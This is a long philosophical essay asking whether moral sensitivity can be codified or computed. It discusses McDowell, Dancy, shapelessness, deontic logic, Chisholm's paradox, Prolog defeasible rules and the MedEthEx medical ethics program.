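McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses kindness as his example. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and not from blind instinct, as a lioness defends her cubs. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement each time. McDowell calls this a reliable sensitivity to requirements, and he counts it as knowledge because it gets things right. The kind person doesn't need the concept of kindness, as long as an act such as offering someone a seat strikes her as the thing to do.

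If Joan also needed an incentive, such as a reputation for good manners, her act would not be kind. McDowell therefore thinks that her sensitivity fully explains the act, and he identifies this sensitivity with the virtue. He adds that people do not have the virtues separately. Suppose a tearful passenger wants a seat that someone else has reserved. A person sensitive only to feelings would give it to him, which may be wrong, so real kindness includes recognizing when a right matters more than someone's feelings. Any virtue's concerns can arise alongside any other's, so McDowell concludes that there is a single complex sensitivity. If a programmer built separate modules for kindness and fairness, each would need the information in the other.

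McDowell also rejects the usual picture of deliberation, in which a person weighs the reasons for an act against the reasons not to do it. Aristotle distinguished virtue from continence, which is doing the right thing after overcoming a desire to do otherwise. On the weighing picture, it is hard to see why virtue is better. McDowell answers that a virtuous person's view of the situation silences the opposing reasons. When courage requires him to face a danger, the danger counts for him, here and now, as no reason at all to run away, rather than as a reason that others outweigh.

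If the woman's discomfort has a weight of 5 and Joan's sore knee a weight of 2, a program that weighs reasons subtracts 2 from 5 and prints "offer the seat". A program that silences reasons reaches the same verdict by a different process, identifying the discomfort as what matters and then ignoring the knee. McDowell still thinks the downsides of an action can be relevant, since he allows in a note that the seriousness of a risk affects whether courage requires facing it. A program based on his model would therefore have to use all the facts to decide which one is salient, and only then ignore the rest.

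The hard part for the program is deciding what is salient, and this is where McDowell denies that there is a code. If there were one, a general principle and a fact about the case would together entail what to do:

1. Anyone who can relieve a person's discomfort at little cost should do so.
2. Joan can relieve this woman's discomfort at little cost by offering her seat.
3. So Joan should offer her seat.

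But the woman might have a bad back and prefer to stand. The principle then needs an exception, or at least a better account of what relieves discomfort. A proud old man might find the same offer humiliating. McDowell thinks that however subtle the code, its author will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, even though they haven't changed their mind.

He gives little direct argument for this. He says that an unprejudiced person should find it implausible that an adult's moral outlook could be codified, and he spends most of his effort on the prejudice that acting rationally means acting consistently, and that acting consistently means following a principle someone could formulate. Without such a principle, it seems, nothing would make Joan's judgements on Monday and Tuesday applications of the same outlook.

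### The "add 2" example

McDowell's reply comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits two functions equally well:

*f(n) = 2n* for every *n*

*g(n) = 2n* for *n* up to 500, and *4n − 1,000* after that

People naturally explain a pupil's correct continuations by supposing that he has grasped the rule, and that this grasp works inside him like clockwork. But any evidence that he has grasped *f* is finite, and is equally evidence that he has grasped *g*. McDowell thinks people are right to be confident that the pupil won't turn out to be following *g*, but that the imagined clockwork adds nothing to this confidence. It rests on people's shared ways of responding, including a sense of what is similar to what. He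 quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who lists shared interests, feelings and senses of humour among the things this agreement depends on.

If that is true even of arithmetic, which has a formula, then a formula is not what makes a practice consistent. So the lack of one in ethics does not show that moral judgements are inconsistent or arbitrary. Someone who ends an argument about a hard case by saying "But don't you see?" may still have noticed something that the other person has missed.

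Gerald Lang argued in 2001 that considerations about rule-following don't support the view that morality can't be codified. Väyrynen reports this criticism in *Shapelessness in Context*, along with a related one from Lang and Alexander Miller that McDowell conflates two questions. The first is whether understanding a moral word consists in knowing some non-moral formula, and the second is whether the things the word applies to share a non-moral pattern. People understood the word "water" long before anyone knew that water is H₂O, so the answer to the first question can be no even when the answer to the second is yes.

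The number series supports Lang. "Add 2" is about as codifiable as an instruction can be, so what Wittgenstein showed about it cannot be evidence that a practice is uncodifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that if Wittgenstein's considerations supported distrust of principles, they would support it wherever people apply concepts or reason. Kantians would not mind this, since their supreme moral principle would be in no worse a position than the basic rules of logic.

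I think McDowell can accept much of this, because he uses the "add 2" example mainly to remove an objection. But then his claim that there is no moral code depends on the expectation that exceptions will keep turning up, and the example doesn't support that expectation.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy has a more specific argument that exceptions will keep turning up, based on the holism of reasons he sets out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. According to holism, a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Dancy thinks this is true of reasons in general, and his clearest example is non-moral.

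An object in front of you looks red. Normally that is a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. The object's looking red is now a reason to believe that it is blue. It does not remain a weak reason for "red" that the drug outweighs, because it has changed sides. If every object is either red or blue, there are four cases:

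| How it looks | Drug taken? | What to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No | Red |
| Blue | No | Blue |
| Red | Yes | Blue |
| Blue | Yes | Red |

A program that gives each feature a fixed weight cannot reproduce this table. Let *x* be 1 if the object looks red and 0 otherwise, let *y* be 1 if you have taken the drug and 0 otherwise, and let the program answer "red" when *ax + by + c* is above zero and "blue" when it is below. The four rows require, in order:

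*a + c > 0*, *c < 0*, *a + b + c < 0*, *b + c > 0*

Adding the first and last gives *a + b + 2c > 0*, and adding the middle two gives *a + b + 2c < 0*, so no choice of weights satisfies both.

Moral reasons, too, seem to count for an act in some cases and against it in others. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but Dancy says it can count in favour when someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. If he is right, a moral theory that gives each consideration a constant weight will get some cases wrong, and so will a program built on one.

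The drug case still follows a rule, which is to believe the object is the colour it looks unless you have taken the drug, and then to believe the opposite. Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Väyrynen have all argued that reasons can vary with context while the variation follows principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant arguably held a view of this kind. On his view, the happiness an act would bring someone counts in its favour if that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Dancy answers that if holism is true, principles could capture morality only by a "cosmic accident". His opponents reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness simply is pleasure without malice, for example, a principle connecting the two is not an accident.

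So holism rules out only the simplest moral codes. Dancy compares what an experienced moral judge knows to knowing how to use "and", which joins things in some sentences but does something else in "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker has learned a range of uses that need not share a common meaning, and can handle new ones. Computer programs trained on text also handle all these uses, though nobody gave them a definition of "and". If moral competence is like competence with "and", the difficulty of stating it in rules may not make it hard to compute.

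### Shapelessness and the argument from learning

Holism concerns single features, while the shapelessness thesis concerns whole categories. McDowell claimed in a 1981 article, which Väyrynen quotes, that there may be no way to group together just the things a moral term applies to using only non-moral terms, however long a list of them someone makes. Margaret Little illustrates this with cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but causing pain with a spinal tap usually isn't. She thinks the only way to say what the cruel acts have in common is to use the concept of cruelty.

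A programmer can add "cruel" to a formal language as an undefined predicate, but something still has to determine which acts count as cruel.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue that moral terms must have a shape, meaning that the things a moral term applies to share a descriptive pattern. An example in their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* shows how closely moral judgement follows descriptive facts. You learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then you learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and you change your mind. Later you learn that many more people died as a result, and you return to your original judgement.

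Their main argument, as Tsu (2012) reconstructs it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is about learning. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to acts they have never come across. They could not do this if the acts had nothing in common. There must therefore be a pattern that learners pick up, though it may be enormously complex and perhaps nobody can put it into words.

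The pattern can consist of several features, with each case having at least one of them, rather than a single feature that all cases share. Wittgenstein thought that games resemble one another as members of a family do. Chess may share one feature with poker, and poker a different one with football. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if every game has at least one of the features *F₁*, *F₂* and *F₃*, then having *F₁* or *F₂* or *F₃* is something all games have in common. Tsu accepts that this would be more than the trivial pattern of being chess or poker or football, which only lists the games.

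Tsu offers several other explanations of how people apply a concept to new cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than what all birds share. Or perhaps they learn defaults, such as that birds fly, together with a sense of when the defaults fail. A third possibility, closer to McDowell, is that what unites the cases lies in the people who use the concept. In Tsu's example, a grown man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone familiar with Chinese tradition sees filial piety, but an outsider could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they are pious.

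These alternatives weaken the claim that all wrong acts must share a feature, but they are much less effective against the claim that a computer could sort wrong acts from others. Suppose that people classify an act by comparing it with remembered examples *p₁, p₂, ..., pₖ*, and call it cruel if it is close enough to at least one of them. Then the cruel acts are those close enough to *p₁*, or to *p₂*, and so on. If closeness depends only on non-moral features, this "or" pattern can be stated in non-moral terms and is easy to program. Jackson, Pettit and Smith had this kind of pattern in mind.

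Tsu objects, however, that Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument depends on what "close" means. They argue that predicates apply because of how things are, so people who treat naturally similar acts differently owe an explanation. Someone who defends abortion, for instance, has to say what is different about infanticide. Tsu replies that "similar" means nothing until someone has chosen a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, yet people call both jade, and whether they count as alike depends on the measure.

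Väyrynen separates a weak version of shapelessness from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of a moral term does not include any non-moral pattern. On the strong version, the things the term correctly applies to share no such pattern, not even one that people could discover only by long inquiry. He finds no direct argument for the strong version and says that, for all he knows, it may be true or false.

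The view that moral sensitivity can't be stated in rules is attractive because moral concepts seem impossible to describe fully in other terms. But Väyrynen points out that the same is true of many other concepts. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" without using the concept, and biologists classify bodily structures that can stay the same when the genes beneath them change. This seems to me the most useful observation in the debate. Machines recognise horses quite well without such a definition, so the lack of one for cruelty is poor evidence that a machine could not recognise it.

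The strong version would be a real obstacle. Debbie Roberts, who also defends shapelessness, finds it implausible that an outsider who did not engage with a community's evaluations could learn to mimic its use of a moral concept. This is partly a prediction about what a learner can do with non-moral descriptions. Marcello Guarini has tested related claims by training small neural networks on moral cases.

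### Ten features and 1,024 situations

Something can be computable without being codifiable. A code, in the sense that matters to McDowell and Dancy, is a set of principles short enough for a person to grasp and apply, whereas a computation can use a rule far too long for anyone to grasp. "Not codifiable" and "not computable" are easy to confuse because both seem to mean that no rule will do.

If ten yes-or-no features described every situation completely, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. The features might include whether someone is in discomfort, whether a seat is free and whether the person deciding has an injury. A complete set of verdicts would label each situation "permissible" or "wrong", so there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of verdicts, a number with 309 digits.

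Now count the short statements. Take any language with 32 characters, which is enough for an alphabet, a space and some punctuation. It has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ texts of 200 characters or less. Each text states at most one set of verdicts, so the share of sets that have a statement this short is below

2¹⁰⁰¹ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 / 2²³,

or about one in eight million. A longer limit does not help much, because 205 characters are enough to write out all 1,024 verdicts in code. Nearly every set of verdicts, in other words, has no statement appreciably shorter than a list of the verdicts themselves, and nobody would call a list of 1,024 unconnected verdicts a moral principle.

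Yet a computer can produce any of these sets from a 128-byte lookup table, just as it could use a lookup table to produce Joan's ten thousand verdicts. So a set of verdicts can be uncodifiable and still be computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides in the dispute over principles accept something close to this. Supervenience guarantees true generalisations that connect complete non-moral descriptions with verdicts, but philosophers on both sides decline to call them principles, because they are massively disjunctive and full of irrelevant detail, and they explain nothing.

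Some programs are longer than a short principle but much shorter than a list of cases, and no person could use them as a principle. Few people could say exactly what makes a scrawled figure a 7, since some sevens have a bar and some look like ones, but mail-sorting machines can read them using a program far smaller than a list of every possible image. If moral sensitivity is like this, McDowell is right that nobody can write it down as a code, but it is still computable.

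The example simplifies the problem by fixing the relevant features in advance. Simon Kirchin describes how refusing a child chocolate may be cruel, but kind if her teeth are at risk, while sharing it may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such variation can continue indefinitely. If there is no limit to the features that can matter, no finite table can list every case. A finite program might still cover them all, as *f(n) = 2n* covers every number, but the lookup argument no longer guarantees that such a program exists, and some functions over infinitely many cases have none.

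Some particularists seem committed to saying that morality is one of these functions. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) attributes to them the view that nobody can specify in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. A program is a finite specification, so this would rule out a program for morality as well as a moral code. Berker thinks the view undermines itself, because to call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an act, and it is hard to know what "counts in favour" means if there is no specifiable way in which reasons add up to a verdict. Lechler, in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists can legitimately speak of reasons without first knowing that reasons always contribute in the direction they favour. That may save the notion of a reason,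 but it gives no ground for believing that the function has no finite specification. Pointing to more exceptions doesn't give such a ground either, because any finite number of exceptions can be listed in a table.

Another limitation of the table is that nobody could learn it from a few cases. Suppose a pupil in the ten-feature world has learned the verdicts for 1,000 of the 1,024 situations and has to guess the other 24. There are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways of completing the table. Each remaining situation is marked "permissible" in exactly half of them and "wrong" in the other half. If all the completions are equally likely, knowing the 1,000 verdicts doesn't help the pupil guess any of the others.

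People do much better with far fewer lessons, and they largely agree with one another about the next case, so what they have learned is not a typical table. This version of the argument from learning survives Tsu's objections because it does not require the pattern to be short, statable or common to all wrong acts. It is also weaker than McKeever and Ridge's view. According to *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), they hold that a practically wise person has internalised a manageable set of principles that together codify all of morality. The paper defends the opposite view, that a particularist can explain how someone knows a particular act to be right without any such set.

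The pupil cannot work out from the lessons alone which completion is correct. To succeed, the pupil must already be inclined to treat the right situations as alike. In the number series, people are inclined towards *f* rather than *g*, although the evidence fits both.

### Going on in the same way

McDowell would say that this inclination is what he has been describing. He points out that moral learners are told or shown what to do in only a few cases, with some talk about why, and then go on to new ones. If they were working out a hidden formula, they would have to make what he calls a leap of divination. He thinks this sort of instruction can change people's sense of which cases are similar because they share a human nature and forms of life. On his view, the consistency of a virtuous person's actions is visible only from inside the practice, because an outsider without that sense would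 not see that a new judgement continues the old ones.

If McDowell is right, an outsider cannot write down, in terms the outsider already understands, a rule that picks out what virtuous people would do. His argument doesn't rule out a mechanism that could do so. He allows that knowledge of a physiological mechanism might give a scientist good grounds for predicting how someone will continue a series. On his account, arithmetic depends on shared ways of responding just as ethics does, yet pocket calculators add correctly. So that dependence can't by itself prevent a machine from getting moral verdicts right.

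The remaining part of the objection concerns where the machine would get its sense of similarity. A programmer who tried to write it down as an outsider would fail. A program could instead learn from the verdicts of people inside the practice, which reflect, perhaps only partly, what those people find alike. Cavell's list includes what people find funny or outrageous. If Joan's sense that two situations are alike depends partly on how they make her feel, a program trained on her verdicts could match them for a long time and then diverge on a case where the feeling would have changed her verdict. To avoid this, the program might need something that affected its verdicts as the feeling affects hers.

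Another of McDowell's examples limits what even perfect agreement would establish. He imagines a man who reaches 1,000 and correctly writes 1,002 and 1,004, but with a sense of dissociation. The numbers no longer seem to him to go on in the same way, and he feels as though habit has taken over from reason. McDowell would not regard this as an exercise of understanding, and he could say the same of a program that gave all of Joan's verdicts. That is an objection to the process and experience claims, but not to the verdict claim.

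On McDowell's view, only someone who already shared the practice could check the program. If the program's output was that Joan should stay seated in a new case where most people thought she should stand, an engineer could not settle the matter with a formula, as a teacher can with the pupil who writes 1,004. Nor could the engineer rely on majority opinion, since McDowell thinks that selfish fantasy distorts people's view of what situations require. Someone who shared the practice would have to look at the case and judge whether the program or the majority was right.

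## Moral reasoning in logic and computer programs

Whatever McDowell's argument shows about codes, logicians have been writing moral reasoning in formal languages for a century, and programmers have turned some of these languages into working systems. Both usually assume they already have a record of the situation, much like the typed record of the carriage, and work out what follows from it. Such a language needs predicates to describe the situation, operators for obligation and permission, and rules for inferring some sentences from others.

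In the carriage example, *Seated(joan)* and *InDiscomfort(woman)* describe the facts, and *Offers(joan, woman)* describes something Joan might do. If *O* abbreviates "it ought to be the case that", then *O Offers(joan, woman)* means that Joan ought to offer the woman her seat.

### Standard deontic logic

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published an early system of this kind in 1926. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, the system had serious technical problems, the worst being that it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. Georg Henrik von Wright revived the subject in the 1950s, and the version textbooks now teach is called standard deontic logic.

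It adds *O* to ordinary propositional logic and defines permission and prohibition in terms of it. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (*Pp = ¬O¬p*), and forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (*Fp = O¬p*). There are two axioms:

- K: *O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)*
- D: *¬(Op ∧ O¬p)*

Under K, if it ought to be that *p → q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*. D rules out conflicting obligations. Two rules of inference allow one to infer *q* from *p* and *p → q*, and to infer *Op* if logic alone proves *p*. The arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any conditional with a false first part counts as true.

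Logicians interpret *O* using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. *Op* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every world where people do all they should. D then amounts to assuming that at least one ideal world exists.

Let *d* stand for "the woman is in discomfort" and *o* for "Joan offers her seat". A simple version of Joan's reasoning takes three lines:

1. *d → Oo*
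2. *d*
3. *Oo*, from 1 and 2

If we add that an injured person may stay seated, *i → P¬o*, and that Joan's knee counts as an injury, *i*, then *P¬o* follows. By definition, *P¬o* means *¬Oo*, which contradicts line 3. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive that Joan ought to pull the emergency brake. A programmer can repair line 1 by writing *(d ∧ ¬i) → Oo*, but would have to rewrite it again for the woman who prefers to stand, and again for the reserved seat.

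Standard deontic logic also cannot represent contributory reasons. Suppose Joan has promised to keep the seat for a friend. She has a reason to give it up and a reason not to, but D rules out treating both as obligations. Dropping D doesn't help much, because *Oo* and *O¬o* together give *O(o ∧ ¬o)*. A contradiction implies everything, so a single conflict would make every *r* obligatory. The operator is therefore better suited to recording Joan's overall verdict than the reasons she weighs in reaching it.

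### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone has failed to do what they should. The difficulty arises even without conflicting reasons. If Joan keeps her seat out of laziness, for example, she should at least offer to hold one of the bags. Apologies, fines and compensation depend on such obligations, so a language that cannot express these obligations leaves out much of moral life.

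The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out Chisholm's four sentences with their most natural translation, where *g* means that Jones goes to help his neighbours and *t* that he tells them he is coming:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes: *Og*
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: *O(g → t)*
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: *¬g → O¬t*
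4. Jones doesn't go: *¬g*

The story is ordinary and seems consistent. But by K, sentence 2 implies *Og → Ot*, which with sentence 1 gives *Ot*. Sentences 3 and 4 give *O¬t*. Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours he is coming and ought not to tell them, which contradicts D.

The obvious response is to translate the conditionals differently. Sentences 2 and 3 look alike in English, and in each the *O* could govern either the whole conditional or only its second part. That gives four combinations:

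| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *O(g → t)* | *¬g → O¬t* | Contradiction |
| *g → Ot* | *¬g → O¬t* | Sentence 2 follows from 4 |
| *O(g → t)* | *O(¬g → ¬t)* | Sentence 3 follows from 1 |
| *g → Ot* | *O(¬g → ¬t)* | Sentence 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

The last three rows are consistent but redundant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* counts this as a failure, since none of the English sentences seems to follow from the others. The redundancy is also a problem because *g → Ot* follows from *¬g* only by the rule that a conditional with a false first part is true. By the same rule, *¬g* also implies "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down."

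These translations also result in bad advice for Jones. The second row implies that he ought to go and not tell them. The third implies that he ought to tell them he is coming, although he is staying at home, and the fourth implies nothing about whether he ought to tell them.

The difficulty is that Jones goes in all the ideal worlds, so they contain no information about what he should do if he stays at home. Peter Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* describes the lesson people have drawn, which is that what someone ought to do depends on the best world they can reach from this one rather than on a perfect world.

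### Conditional obligations and defeasible rules

One way to apply that lesson is to rank all the worlds instead of dividing them into ideal ones and the rest. Write *O(q | p)* for "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*", and count it as true when *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds. For Jones, the ranking could be, from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
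3. He stays at home and doesn't tell them.
4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

In the best world he goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so *O(t | g)* is true. In the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them, so *O(¬t | ¬g)* is also true. All four of Chisholm's sentences can now be true together, and none follows from the rest. Van der Torre and Tan describe contrary-to-duty obligations as referring to sub-ideal circumstances, which the lower-ranked worlds represent.

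However, Jones is sitting at home and wants to know what to do. He can't simply conclude *O¬t* from *O(¬t | ¬g)* and *¬g*, because he tells his neighbours in the best world, which makes *Ot* true unconditionally, and the contradiction would return. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith DeCew's answer is that a condition must be settled, and not merely true, before someone may draw the unconditional conclusion. Jones ought to go and to tell his neighbours if he can still catch a bus, but once the last bus has left, he ought not to tell them. To express this, the language needs to represent time or what an agent can still change.

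José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to do this by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. In their system, someone who has decided to break a promise has an ideal obligation to keep it and an actual obligation to apologise. This avoids the contradiction, but it lets people off too easily. If Joan decided to stay seated, her actual obligation would be only to hold a bag, even though she could still stand up.

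Another repair makes the conditional defeasible, so that it states what normally follows and can be overridden by contrary information. In Daniel Bonevac's system, "if *A*, then *B*" means that *B* holds in all the worlds that are normal as far as *A* is concerned. When two such rules conflict, the one triggered by an actual fact takes precedence, so Jones should not tell his neighbours he is coming, and nothing supports the opposite conclusion.

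According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach probably can't explain the difference between violating a duty and having it defeated. That difference matters for representing moral experience. If Joan's injury defeats her duty to offer the seat, she has nothing to regret, but if she ignores the duty, she may owe the woman an apology. A program that deletes the duty in both cases keeps no record of what she should feel guilty about.

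Programmers nevertheless find defeasible rules convenient. Here is one for the train in Prolog, a language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
should_offer(X, Y) :- seated(X), in_discomfort(Y), not excused(X).
excused(X) :- injured(X).
```

Here "not" means that the program cannot prove that X has an excuse. Without any mention of an injury, the program concludes that Joan should offer her seat. If someone adds *injured(joan)*, the program withdraws that conclusion without contradiction. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because adding information can remove conclusions.

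Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, use this method for exceptions to exceptions. In their program, an act with bad effects is wrong unless it is a reaction that has an acceptable motive and is not out of proportion to its cause. They apply it to five agents. The program classifies it as wrong to injure someone after a gentle invitation, to respond to an insult with violence, or to lie in response to a valid accusation. It allows injuring someone in response to a physical attack and telling a lie that saves the life of a falsely accused friend.

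Lanzarone and Gobbo present the insulted agent as an exception to an exception, because violent self-defence is out of proportion to an insult. As printed, though, the program never checks proportion. Its facts list no acceptable motive for reacting to an insult, so the excuse fails one step earlier. The verdict is right, but the program doesn't reach it the way they describe, so even a dozen lines of code can satisfy the verdict claim without satisfying the process claim.

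Defeasible rules give a formalist, someone who thinks moral reasoning can be written in a formal language, a partial answer to McDowell. Nobody has to list every exception in advance, because the program can assume that a case is normal and revise its conclusion later. But the program then treats missing information as evidence that the case is normal. If nobody has entered Joan's injury, the program will not excuse her.

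### The Andersons' medical program

The logics described so far use rules that somebody has already written. The Andersons wanted a program to find such a rule from cases on which ethicists agree. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two programs, starting with a simpler one that does no learning.

The simpler program, Jeremy, implements the view that the right act produces the greatest net pleasure. For each person affected, a user estimates the pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. If offering the seat is very likely to please the woman a lot and to displease Joan somewhat, the act scores *2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.8*. Anderson and colleagues think a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person could, but they reject the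 theory because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five.

They prefer the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between duties. The second program, MedEthEx, learns a principle for resolving them in one kind of medical dilemma, where a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

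Three duties are relevant: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. For each action, a user scores each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it:

| Action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
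|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The ethicists' answer is to accept, since the patient's decision is fully autonomous. The program works with the differences in the bottom row, always subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It learned from four cases:

| Case | Right action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
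|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Refusal, because of false rumours, of a drug that only eases symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Cancer patient in denial refuses treatment that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Patient, apparently depressed, refuses safe surgery for a facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

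Fixed weights for the duties cannot produce these answers. If the weights are *h*, *b* and *a*, the weighted sum must be positive in every row. Case 2 requires *a > b* and case 4 requires *2b > a*, so *b* and *a* are both positive. Case 3 requires *h + b > a*, but case 1 requires *3a > 4(h + b)*. Together these give *3a > 4a*, which is impossible because *a* is positive. Anderson and colleagues chose a different method partly because they considered such weights not expressive enough.

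Their method was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples here were the same four cases with the actions swapped. Starting from one positive case, the program lowers the minimum difference required for each duty, provided that the rule doesn't come to cover a negative case. It then does the same for any positive case that remains uncovered. It learned that the first action is better than the second if at least one of these conditions holds, where each number is a difference in favour of the first action:

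```
autonomy ≥ 3
harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2
```

In words, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to benefit the patient. A person can understand and apply this principle, so it is a small counterexample to the idea that conflicts between duties always resist codification. Because it consists of explicit rules, a program can also check it for consistency. Anderson and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from deep learning systems, which lack such rules.

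The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, however, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The principle recommends accepting the refusal in 11 cases and trying again in 7. The program generalised from 4 cases to the other 14, but the project's own ethicist and published work by two bioethicists supplied the standard of correctness.

The scores also contain most of the moral judgement. Whether a refusal gets +2 or only +1 for autonomy depends on whether the patient understands the situation and is free of pressure, pain and irrational fear. The religious patient meets these conditions but the man who believes false rumours does not, a distinction many people would dispute. MedEthEx has an interface that turns a user's answers into scores, but ethicists wrote the questions. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making in the Health-Care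 Sector* describes a later medical advisory program that represents more of this judgement. It uses a network of weighted causal links to connect facts about a patient, such as whether they are of age, with principles such as beneficence, but someone still has to decide which facts to include.

### Which theories programmers have implemented

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys a field that has grown well beyond medicine. It classifies systems by where their ethical guidance comes from, how they reach decisions and how researchers evaluate them.

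| Source of guidance | Examples that programmers have used |
|---|---|
| General rules | Kant's categorical imperative, Ross's duties, the doctrine of double effect, Asimov's laws of robotics |
| Rules for one domain | Principles of biomedical ethics, laws of war, rules of the air, the Highway Code |
| Consequences | Act and rule utilitarianism, the least bad consequence |
| Virtues | Several systems, without a shared set of rules |
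| Examples | Judgements from experts or from surveys of the public |

The doctrine of double effect allows some acts that cause harm if the harm is an unintended side effect, so a program that implements it has to represent what an agent intends as well as what happens. Top-down systems start from a theory and use logic or numerical utilities. Bottom-up systems learn from examples, and the survey lists case-based reasoning, supervised learning, reinforcement learning and inductive logic programming. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

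A 2017 system by Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is listed under Kant's imperative and under both act and rule utilitarianism. A formal language that can express rival theories is useful for comparing them, but being able to express them gives no reason to believe one over another.

Evaluation has the same limitation. Researchers use experiments and formal methods to measure computational efficiency and ethical performance, which Zhong and colleagues divide into normative and descriptive kinds. A proof that a program always obeys its version of Kant's imperative is a strong result about the program, but it provides no evidence about whether most people, or Kant, would accept the program's verdict on a new case. Comparing the program's verdicts with people's judgements provides evidence only about what people think. Neither method would detect that the program applies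 a predicate such as "uses someone merely as a means" to the wrong acts, unless somebody checked the predicate separately.

### Thick terms and precedents

Predicates cause the most trouble when they contain a moral judgement. "Cruel" is what philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a thick term, because it describes an act and evaluates it at once. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, since it condemns an act while conveying little about what the act is like. A programmer might try to separate the two parts of "cruel":

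```
cruel(X) :- causes_suffering(X), done_for_pleasure(X).
wrong(X) :- cruel(X).
```

Forgetting to invite someone to a party can be cruel even if nobody enjoys it, so a definition of cruelty that requires enjoyment would miss this case. Those who think moral terms are shapeless expect every definition of a moral term in non-moral terms to fail.

The formalist can answer that courts use precedents to apply vague words. Lanzarone and Gobbo propose treating moral terms the same way, through explanation-based learning, which derives a concrete rule from general rules and a decided case. For instance, to obey Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, a robot has to decide whether psychological harm is injury.

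Suppose the general rules are that humiliating someone for fun is cruel, and that mocking the way a person speaks humiliates them. In the decided case, Tom mocked Ann's stammer for fun on a Tuesday in the canteen. The program proves from the rules that Tom was cruel. It then drops the day and the place, which the proof did not need, and replaces the names with variables. The resulting rule is that anyone who mocks someone's stammer for fun is cruel, and a program can apply it without a definition of "humiliate".

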